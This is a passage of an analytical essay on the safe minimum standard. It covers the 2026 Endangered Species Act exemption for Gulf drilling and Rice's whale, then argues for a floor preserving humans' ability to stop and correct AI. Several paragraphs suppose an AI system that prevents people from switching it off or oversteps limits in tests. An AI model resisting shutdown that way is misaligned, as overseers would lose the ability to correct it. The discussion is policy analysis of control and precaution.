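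The Committee met on 31 March and voted unanimously for the exemption in about 15 minutes. Most members said they had no discretion to refuse. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), they concluded that the ordinary application process and standards did not apply. The exemption covers all exploration, development and production in the federal programme for as long as those activities continue. In 1992, by contrast, the Committee had judged timber sales one by one.

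The order contains no estimate of the cost of protecting the whale, or any finding that the cost would be too high. The order would have been difficult to justify under the ordinary test. If the Service's jeopardy finding was right, the first condition was not met, because the Service had also found an alternative. If the Louisiana court was right that the finding was flawed, the government had not yet shown that there was any conflict to resolve.

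#### The government's case

Hegseth's argument was mainly about lawsuits, which he said were "beginning to chill oil and gas development" (Stevenson, *Trump officials focus on litigation in endangered species exemption*, 2026). If a court struck down the 2025 opinion, companies would lose the legal protection it gave them when their work harmed listed animals, and he feared that production would stop. He argued that the country needed the oil for its economy and its armed forces, some of whose bases get fuel directly from Gulf refineries. He also pointed to the war with Iran, which had disrupted world supplies. A Justice Department official quoted in RTTNews' *Court Dismisses Challenge To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026) said the Gulf produces 15 per cent of the nation's oil.

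This is worst-case reasoning about the cost of protection instead of the loss of the species. A sudden halt to 15 per cent of the country's oil production during a war might well be an intolerable cost. Applying a cost cap also requires judging how likely that halt was and whether a smaller step would have prevented it.

#### The critics' case

In *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts* (Notice & Comment, 2026), the lawyers Andrew Mergen and Erika Kranz see no sign that a court was about to halt drilling, and they point out that judges already consider disruption before striking down an opinion. They also object that earlier military exemptions from environmental laws covered the armed forces' own activities, such as naval exercises, while this one covers private companies because other people might sue.

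The record supports the view that a shutdown was unlikely. A Maryland court struck down the previous opinion in August 2024, but, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision For Oil And Gas* (2026), the court delayed the effect for several months so that the agency could write a new one. In a press release in Biz New Orleans' *Louisiana Wildlife Federation Joins Lawsuit Against Endangered Species Committee* (2026), the challengers say that the review of harm to species has never halted drilling or production in the Gulf, where oil output was at record highs. The challengers are parties to the dispute, but protections that were in force during record output don't look intolerably expensive.

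The government's fear had some basis, because a past delay does not bind the next judge. But the Secretary could have addressed it with a narrower measure, such as waiting until a court threatened to halt production and then seeking an exemption for the work at risk.

#### What protection remains

The Committee kept the protective measures already in the oil and gas programme, including some for Rice's whale. However, the Service had taken these measures into account when it found jeopardy, and the order does not require the alternative that the Service proposed. If the Service's biology was right, the remaining measures are not enough to avoid jeopardy.

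The Marine Mammal Protection Act also still protects the whale, and it has no equivalent of the Committee. Its formula for potential biological removal limits deaths from all human causes by multiplying the minimum population estimate by half the growth rate and a recovery factor. With federal biologists' minimum estimate of 34 whales, a growth rate of 4 per cent and a recovery factor of 0.1, the limit is 34 × 0.02 × 0.1, or only about 0.07 deaths a year, which is one whale every 15 years.

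### The lawsuits so far

By June 2026 the Justice Department had counted seven pending challenges to the exemption. Three were in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and four were in the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Environmental groups argued that the Committee may act only after an application, a hearing and a finding that no alternative exists. Earthjustice added in its complaint that Hegseth had offered no evidence of an "irreconcilable conflict" between drilling and the Act. The government replied that his finding removed all the usual requirements and that only courts of appeals could hear a challenge.

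The government has won every ruling so far, but no court has decided that the exemption was lawful. On 25 June the Maryland court dismissed the older lawsuit over the 2025 opinion because the exemption had left nothing to decide. In November the Washington court dismissed the three cases before it for lack of jurisdiction. According to Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026), the environmental groups had meanwhile withdrawn their petitions in the Fifth Circuit, but they have 60 days to appeal the Washington rulings.

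In the remaining case, oil and gas interests object to the conditions. The Fifth Circuit will hear argument on 6 January 2027 about whether the Committee can require protective measures when it grants an exemption. If the oil and gas interests win, the whale could lose the measures that the order kept. That court has no pending case on whether fear of litigation can count as a national security reason.

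Randall and Farmer wanted an extraordinary decision process before a society abandoned a safe minimum standard, and the ordinary exemption procedure comes close to one. The national-security clause, as the government reads it, lets one official skip the hearing, the report and the comparison of benefits. A real emergency may leave no time for these steps, but the clause sets no time limit on the exemption and requires no review afterward, so a hasty decision can remain in force for decades.

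### Changes to the regulations

The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations, which successive administrations have rewritten. The first Trump administration loosened the consultation rules in 2019, and the Biden administration reversed some of the changes in 2024. On 30 March 2026, the day before the Committee met, a federal district court struck down four provisions of the consultation rules. The law firm Bracewell (2026) reports that the court restored the pre-2019 versions, tightening the standards for assessing effects on species and for relying on promised protective measures. Those versions apply unless a higher court or a new final rule displaces them.

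The administration had proposed changes in the other direction. In November 2025 the two Services published four proposals that would largely bring back the 2019 approach. One would delete the requirement to make listing decisions "without reference to possible economic or other impacts". Officials could then publish a cost estimate when they listed a species, although the Act would still forbid them to base the listing on it.

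Bishop would have welcomed part of this, since he wanted the public to see what protection costs. But when the Service lists a species, nobody has yet worked out the cheapest way to save it, and in the Virgin River the choice of method changed the cost almost threefold. A cost estimate made at that stage may therefore be too high, and it could put pressure on biologists who are supposed to judge only the risk of extinction.

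### Has the Act worked?

In *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2019), Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues estimated that the law had prevented about 291 extinctions. They found that only four species had certainly died out after gaining protection and another 22 possibly had, while 39 had fully recovered. To estimate how many would have died out without the Act, they assumed that an unprotected species had a 67 per cent chance of extinction over a century and applied this rate to the time species had spent on the list.

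The estimate of 291 depends heavily on the 67 per cent extinction risk, which nobody has measured for these species. If the true risk was half as high, the Act would have prevented fewer than half as many extinctions. The authors worked for the Center for Biological Diversity, which often sues to enforce the Act. Their count of actual extinctions is more reliable than their estimate of prevented ones, but it omits 71 listed species that had probably vanished before protection began. It would be unfair to blame the Act for those losses, but they show how late the government can act.

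*The effectiveness of the US endangered species act* (Ferraro, McIntosh and Ospina, 2007) compared listed species with similar unlisted ones. It found that listed species with substantial government funding tended to improve, while listing without it was on average harmful. The study measured improvement with a coarse ranking of extinction risk, and listed species may differ from their matches in unrecorded ways. But the result fits with *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003), which showed that forest owners in North Carolina cut their trees earlier when red-cockaded woodpeckers lived nearby, before the birds could move in and bring restrictions.

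Late listing may explain why so few species recover. *What Exactly Is an Endangered Species?* (Wilcove, McMillan and Winston, 1993) found that the median vertebrate had 1,075 individuals left when the government listed it, and the median plant fewer than 120. *Too few, too late* (Eberhard, Wilcove and Dobson, 2022) found that populations were also small at later listings, and that funding per species had fallen. The Act usually begins to protect a species when it is already in or near the critical zone, too late for the cheap early action that Ciriacy-Wantrup had in mind.

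Even so, the Act rarely stops a project. Malcom and Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act*, examined 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between 2008 and 2015, and found none in which a finding of jeopardy stopped a project or forced extensive changes. This helps explain why so few people have asked the Committee for an exemption. The data exclude marine consultations and projects that developers abandoned before applying, and they don't show the cost of redesigning projects during consultation. They also don't show whether the Service set the minimum standard high enough, because an agency that hardly ever finds jeopardy might be missing some cases.

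### How Europe makes exceptions

The European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992 allows exceptions more openly but attaches conditions to each. It requires member states to protect a network of sites, Natura 2000, as well as individual species. Under Article 6(3), authorities may approve a project only once they are sure that it will not harm the integrity of a site. The European Court of Justice ruled in *Waddenzee* (2004) that no reasonable scientific doubt may remain. This standard of proof is much stricter than "not likely to jeopardise", and Bishop's version of the rule does not specify one.

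If a project fails this test, Article 6(4) still allows it on these terms:

1. No alternative solution exists.
2. There are imperative reasons of overriding public interest, which may be social or economic.
3. The member state takes all the compensatory measures needed to keep the network as a whole coherent, and informs the European Commission.

The Directive accepts fewer reasons for sites with the most endangered habitats or species, which it calls priority types. A government may rely on human health, public safety or major environmental benefits, but it needs the Commission's opinion before relying on any other reason.

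Article 6(4) has no cost cap either. A government can have an overriding interest in building even if it could easily afford to protect the site. The main difference from American law is that every exception requires compensation. When the port of Rotterdam expanded into the sea, it destroyed about 2,500 hectares of protected seabed. The Dutch government committed to restricting fishing over about 25,000 hectares, reasoning that a 10 per cent improvement in an area ten times as large would make up for the loss.

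This compensation is for nature, whereas the payments in Hampicke's argument go to people. It discourages unnecessary exceptions, because the developer or the state has to pay for them. But it works only if the promised improvement happens, and only for habitat that people can restore or replace. No restoration elsewhere could compensate for the loss of a species like Rice's whale, which has only one population.

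Since 2023, EU law has presumed that most renewable energy projects are in the overriding public interest when authorities apply Article 6(4). Like a finding of national security, this presumption means the developer does not have to argue that the project is important enough. But the developer must still show that there is no alternative, and the member state must compensate for the damage.

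## Could the rule guide precaution against irreversible outcomes of AI?

Nobody appears to have applied the safe minimum standard to artificial intelligence by name, though some works use related approaches. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI already meets the legal test of the precautionary principle, because many leading experts fear "serious or irreversible damage" and scientific disagreement does not excuse delay. Several economists have instead calculated how much society should spend, or how long it should wait, to reduce the danger. Applying Bishop's rule to AI is therefore an analogy that still needs testing and has no established defenders.

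AI risk has two of the features that the rule was designed for. Some of the possible losses are permanent, and there is no record from which to calculate the odds. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. These estimates are opinions about an event that has never happened. According to a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the standard tools of economics suit marginal changes and risks that people can price, which do not include human extinction.

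### What would the floor protect?

AI is not a renewable resource, so applying the rule to it first requires identifying something that people could deplete and might want to conserve. A plausible candidate is their ability to stop and correct AI systems. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, treats this ability as a basic condition of safety, requiring that a person be able to shut a system down or change its objective at any time.

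This ability resembles a renewable resource because it needs upkeep, and people can rebuild it if they start early enough. Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system balance the national grid. In the first year, its engineers can switch the system off and run the grid by hand within ten minutes. Fifteen years later, those engineers have retired, and the company has rebuilt the grid around decisions that no human could make fast enough. The switch still works, but using it would black out the country. The company could train new engineers and rebuild the grid again, but if the cost were more than anyone would pay, the loss would be economically irreversible. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives a milder example. Once secondary schools have adopted chatbots, withdrawing them may be impossible, even if they turn out to harm learning.

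People could also lose control of an AI system as permanently as they lost the passenger pigeon. If the system became able to prevent people from switching it off, they might be unable to regain control at any price. This could happen suddenly, whereas the grid company's dependence grows over years and anyone who looks can measure it.

| Part of the rule | Marsh birds | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What people want to keep | The flock | Their ability to stop and correct AI systems |
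| Floor | 900 adults | Operators can withdraw any system within a set time and manage without it |
| Sign of the critical zone | Restoring the flock becomes much more expensive | Withdrawal would cause serious disruption, or a system oversteps its limits in tests |
| Cost that might be intolerable | Lost farmland | Lost medicines, income or security that only a system breaching the floor could provide |
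| Who grants exceptions | A body independent of the drainage company | A body independent of the developers |

As in conservation, officials could define the floor by a number, a condition or a practice. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) proposes a number, a worldwide cap of 10²⁴ arithmetical operations for training any one system. That is roughly the amount used to train ChatGPT, and developers have since trained much larger models, so they would now have to scale back to meet the cap. As a practice, Miotti suggests that regulators hold drills to find out how long it takes to halt a training run or withdraw a system from use.

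Ciriacy-Wantrup's preference for practices over numbers fits this case well, because a regulator can time a drill without knowing where the point of no return lies. The grid company could pass by keeping enough trained engineers. But a drill tests only an emergency somebody thought of, so the company could pass every one and still depend on the system in ways no drill had tested.

### Limits that developers set for themselves

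The leading developers already have rules about when to stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in 2025, ranks dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. If OpenAI has not worked out safeguards strict enough for "Critical", the framework requires it to halt further development. The "Critical" level therefore works more like the edge of the critical zone than like a floor, because development may continue beyond it under stricter safeguards.

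These levels measure a model's capability. A floor based on human control would depend instead on whether a model stays within the limits people have set, which even a less capable model might fail to do.

Anthropic's policy has something like the rule's exception for intolerable cost. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Adequate safeguards are the minimum standard here, and the company may give them up when keeping them would set it too far back against competitors.

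Bishop's cap, however, concerns the cost to society. If one developer fell behind while others supplied similar products, the public might lose very little, even if the company lost a great deal. A better public reason for the condition is that a pause might not keep anyone safe if a less careful rival would take the lead. But that is a doubt about whether the pause would work, rather than about its cost to society. The size of a company's lead doesn't distinguish a pause that is affordable but useless from one that is effective but very expensive.

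Both companies choose their own floor and decide when the cost of keeping it is too high. In American law, by contrast, the Endangered Species Committee decides whether to exempt a project from species protection, and its members don't work for the applicant. Miotti complained that the first AI policies of this kind, which appeared in 2023, let companies decide how much risk was acceptable and set their promises aside if they judged a competitor to be reckless, and that nobody outside could enforce those promises.

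Miotti also objects that these policies let development continue until tests reveal a danger. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would instead put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that the risk is below an acceptable level, as manufacturers in other high-risk industries must. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, also draw lessons from nuclear energy and aviation. The safe minimum standard likewise puts the burden on the developer, but its cost cap also lets the developer argue that the cost of precaution is intolerable.

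A written rule to halt development is better than none, but Miotti's point about enforcement still applies. OpenAI decides whether its own safeguards are strict enough, and Anthropic's revision in February shows that a company can withdraw a promise to stop.

### A catastrophe or a cure

In the insurance game, society pays a small premium to avoid a possible disaster. Suppose, using invented figures, that restraining AI would cost $10 trillion in lost income and that unrestrained AI might cause a catastrophe costing $300 trillion. Restraint is the better choice under both minimax loss and minimax regret, because $10 trillion is much less than $300 trillion.

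In an AI version of the lottery game, AI replaces the plant as the possible source of a cure. A pandemic is already coming and will cause a loss of 300 unless AI finds a cure in time, which it may or may not do. A general halt to AI guarantees a loss of 310. Going ahead loses nothing if AI finds the cure and 300 if it doesn't. Both losses are smaller than 310, so going ahead is the better choice under every sensible rule.

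Both dangers may be present at once. The table adds a third option, which is to keep AI under human control but let it search for the cure.

| | AI could find the cure | AI is harmless but can't find a cure | Unrestrained AI would cause a second catastrophe | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt AI generally | 310 | 310 | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| Keep a narrow floor | 10 | 310 | 310 | 310 | 10 |
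| Go ahead without limits | 0 | 300 | 600 | 600 | 290 |

If the only choices were a general halt and going ahead without limits, minimax loss would favour the halt and minimax regret would narrowly favour going ahead. If the loss from the AI catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 300, the worst regret from going ahead would rise to 990 and both rules would favour the halt. The narrow floor does at least as well as the halt in every column, and it has by far the smallest regret.

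That result assumes that a system under human control could find the cure just as well, at a cost of no more than 10. If only a system that people cannot correct could find it, the middle row would be the same as the top one. A defender of the narrow floor must therefore argue that the most important benefits of AI don't require giving up control. The table doesn't show whether that is true, and the answer may differ between a vaccine and, say, a defence against attacks by other AI systems.

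Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, used probabilities instead of the worst case to ask how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking. In his model, society decides once whether to use advanced AI, which has some probability of killing everyone and otherwise makes people richer. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year. He assumes that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, which matches the values American policymakers use.

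The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. The calculation below uses a coefficient of 2.

1. Without AI, the welfare of present and future people comes to 325 in the model's units.
2. If AI speeds up growth and nobody dies from it, welfare is 342. The gain is small because people who are already comfortable get less and less from each addition to their income.
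3. A gamble on AI breaks even when the chance of survival times 342 equals 325. That chance is about 95 per cent, so the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 4.9 per cent.
4. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, welfare rises to 458 and the highest acceptable risk is 29 per cent.

With a coefficient of 3, the two limits are 1.9 and 26.5 per cent. Even immediate infinite consumption would raise the first limit only to 2.6 per cent. But with a coefficient close to 1, extra consumption loses value much more slowly, so society should accept a risk of 35 per cent for growth alone.

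These results make the forgone benefits much harder to dismiss. If AI brought only wealth, an already rich society could easily bear the cost of caution. But if it also brought cures, some people would die waiting for them, and those deaths are irreversible too. Greater concern for the future doesn't always favour caution. When Jones gave future people more weight and assumed that AI would halve the death rate, the acceptable risk rose above 90 per cent, because so many later generations would live longer.

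The model leaves out the option of waiting, which is the choice that matters most to the safe minimum standard. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until people can make it safer. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, as his assumptions suggest, a year's delay would add 0.5 percentage points to each person's chance of dying. For people alive today, and leaving income aside, the delay is therefore worth it if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. The model also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. As Jones notes, many people would disagree and would accept less risk.

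### Is the floor cheap?

Ciriacy-Wantrup's argument relied on the safe minimum standard costing little. Economists haven't yet estimated what keeping human control over AI would cost, but they have estimated what reducing the risk from AI would be worth. Jones starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically spend to save one life. At that rate, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death, which is more than America's yearly output per person.

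Spending is useful only if it reduces the risk, so his 2025 paper adds assumptions about how effective spending would be. It assumes a 1 per cent risk that arrives once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. The paper gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national output every year for the ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

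| Changed assumption | Best yearly spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output eliminates a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, usually because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In the basic case, for instance, making spending five times less effective is enough to bring the best amount down to zero.

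The figures show what safety may be worth, so they support a high cost cap, but they don't show that a safe minimum standard would be cheap to meet. They also don't describe such a standard, because spending 15.8 per cent of output for a decade lowers the risk only from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which leaves most of the danger in place. A standard that cost 1 per cent of output would be a bargain by comparison, but one may not exist.

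Even 1 per cent is more than $310 billion a year for the United States, according to Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school that also quotes Jones as saying the right amount is far above current spending. Bishop could compare the cost of saving the condor with spending on chewing gum, but this sum is too large for that comparison. Jones instead compares it with the response to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output because of a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people. He admits there is little reason to think the country chose the right amount.

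The case for precaution doesn't depend on a duty to the distant future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports more effort to prevent catastrophes. In their view, democratic governments can't rely on the welfare of all possible future people, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. This is in effect an argument for a cost cap, since someone who counts trillions of future lives will find almost no cost intolerable, and voters are unlikely to accept a rule without a limit.

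#### The price of waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might prove harmful after it is too late to go back. In their model, each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the industries that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage grows with the new technology's power. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one will ever come.

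In their numerical example, output grows by 2 per cent a year with the old technology and 2.6 per cent with the new one. The two start out equally productive, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The chance of a disaster is 20 per cent at first, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries that have switched could not switch back. The damage would be between one and five times an industry's output. For an industry where the damage would be three times output, their formula works out as follows after 35 years without a disaster.

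1. The new technology is now 23 per cent more productive, so switching would gain 0.23 of a year's old output each year.
2. The chance that a disaster is still to come has fallen from 20 to about 4.2 per cent. The chance that it comes in the next year and leaves the industry stuck is about 0.1 per cent.
3. Being stuck would cost the equivalent of about 226 years of the old output. Of this, 50 is the old output the industry would lose, and 176 is the damage in excess of what the new technology produces.
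4. The expected loss, 0.1 per cent of 226, is also about 0.23. The industry should therefore switch at about this point, and not earlier.

The least dangerous industries should switch to the new technology first and the most dangerous last, over about 40 years. If the technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year instead of 2.6, the switch takes almost 60 years. A more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly here because it would also do more harm.

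The model gives a reason to think that early caution sacrifices little output. In the first year, an industry that waits loses at most 0.6 per cent of its output, because the new technology is hardly better than the old one. By year 35, the same wait loses it 23 per cent. The benefit of waiting is information, as in quasi-option value, but in this model the only information is that the disaster has not happened.

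The exact number of years is unreliable. In the faster case, the damage grows at almost the same rate as the model discounts it, so a permanent loss counts as much as 500 years of damage at the first year's level. At 2.6 per cent growth, it counts as much as only 71 years. Acemoglu and Lensman warn of huge uncertainty about the values and say that preventing misuse could make faster adoption best. They also assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2024) considers what happens if people discover harms through use. Learning this way generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly if people can reverse the adoption.

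The two results are compatible if the floor protects the ability to reverse a decision. A school that can still teach without chatbots can try them, find out whether they harm learning, and stop if they do. If it loses that ability, it can still discover the harm but can no longer act on it. Such a floor would permit experiments that produce information and rule out only the commitments that make the information useless.

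### A threshold nobody has observed

Biologists disagree about how many grizzly bears are enough, but they have seen many populations shrink, recover and die out. Nobody has seen people permanently lose control of AI, so there is no record of how much control they could give up and still get back. Bronwyn Howell, who wrote the American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), contrasts AI with medicines in an interview the institute published. Tests show roughly which dose of a drug is safe before doctors prescribe it. With AI, she says, we don't know everything the systems can do or which harms we are trying to prevent, so precautions may block something useful.

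This is nescience in Bishop and Scott's sense, and it weakens any floor set at a particular level of capability. If researchers can't say whether a model at the "Critical" level is close to the threshold or far from it, they can only guess how much margin to leave. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management* argues instead that ignorance is a reason for the strictest precautions. Scientists handle a virus of unknown deadliness in the most secure laboratories until they learn more. But society loses little by keeping a virus in the laboratory while scientists study it. It would lose far more if AI were treated as strictly, because companies and households already use AI every day.

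The objection is weaker against a floor based on dependence, because the grid company can find out how long its engineers need to take over without knowing what future AI systems will be able to do. Officials would still have to choose between ten minutes and an hour, but they could observe the consequences of a blackout of each length. A floor matters most for loss of control to a system that resists shutdown, but officials have nothing comparable to observe in that case.

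### When rivals keep going

A landowner can save a marsh by leaving it alone, but a single AI developer can't maintain a safe minimum standard for everyone. Gilson quotes Jones's description of the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A laboratory that slows down can expect the others to continue, so if it believes it is more careful than they are, it may conclude that it should continue too.

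Rivalry also changes the result of the insurance game. If a competitor builds the dangerous system anyway, a country that held back loses 10 through its own restraint and 300 in the catastrophe, or 310 in total. It would have lost 300 by going ahead. Minimax loss then favours joining the race, for the same reason that it favoured giving up a plant whose rescue might fail. Minimax regret still favours restraint, since the worst regret is 10 from holding back in vain and 290 from racing when restraint would have worked. This reasoning is sound only if restraint has a real chance of working, and that chance may be very small for a single company acting alone.

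In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt the technology too early even without a race, because they bear only part of the damage. The industries that should wait longest may also be the first to switch. For example, spreading disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media company. Taxes could correct this if regulators knew the damage in each industry. When they don't, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology only in the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen.

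Fishing has the same structure as the AI race. A crew that stays in port just leaves more fish for the others, so governments limit the total catch. Several authors want governments to set limits on AI too. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building superhuman AI, says that governments would have to restrain companies and then make agreements to restrain themselves. It distinguishes what they should prohibit, mainly a runaway advance to superintelligence, from the powerful systems they should manage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but preserve access to safe, current AI applications.

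Miotti thinks such limits are practical because only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, and the computing equipment they need is expensive and concentrated in a few places. In Gilson's article, Jones says countries have so far contained the danger of nuclear weapons, but he doubts the comparison will last. A few governments controlled the nuclear button, while AI might one day put something like it within reach of eight billion people. If so, an agreement will become harder to reach as the technology becomes cheaper, so Farmer and Randall's argument for acting early applies here too.

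Coordination would also change how officials apply the cost cap. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to competitors, but if all of them pause together, none falls behind the others. The remaining cost would be the public's loss from slower growth and later cures, which is the cost Bishop's rule is about. Anthropic's condition would then matter little, because a company doesn't need a lead over rivals that have also stopped.

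### Precaution and its critics

The wider dispute over AI policy is mostly about the precautionary principle. Its supporters argue that conclusive proof of an irreversible harm may come too late, and that those who create the risk should show that it is acceptable. Its critics have three main objections, and the safe minimum standard addresses some better than others.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the precautionary principle hopelessly vague because it doesn't specify how much precaution is enough. He also finds it incoherent because regulation can do harm too. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics project at the University of Texas, applies both objections to AI and concludes that the principle probably offers little help. Strict limits might prevent the next advance in vaccines, and nobody knows enough to say whether that would be worse than the dangers of AI. The safe minimum standard answers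 the second objection better than the first, because its cost cap requires officials to count lost vaccines along with lost profits, but Bishop's rule doesn't specify where the cap lies either.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute objected to a draft of the European Union's AI Act that would have made developers reduce risks "as far as possible". Taken literally, such a duty never ends, because a developer can always add one more safeguard. The safe minimum standard avoids this problem by setting a floor. Once a system is above the floor, the developer has met the standard, and whether further safeguards are worthwhile depends on their costs and benefits.

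In AEI's report, Howell proposes regulating particular uses of AI case by case as an alternative to general rules. She argues that the European approach grew out of an older kind of AI and suits systems like ChatGPT poorly, and that precaution can distort priorities, protect established firms and discourage innovation. Her approach works well for a tool that reads X-rays, because hospitals can test the tool against their patients' results. It is less suited to a general system that escapes human control, because the danger isn't confined to any one use and no regulator of hospitals or banks would be responsible for it.

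A narrow minimum standard could cover that gap and leave the rest to Howell's method. For dependence on AI, the cost would probably be modest. The grid company would have to pay some engineers to practise a job that a machine usually does better, but that would cost much less than giving up the machine. For the most capable models, the cost is much less certain. If developers can keep such a model under human control only by making it less useful or holding it back for years, the standard could delay the cures that Jones found most valuable. Nobody has yet measured that loss.
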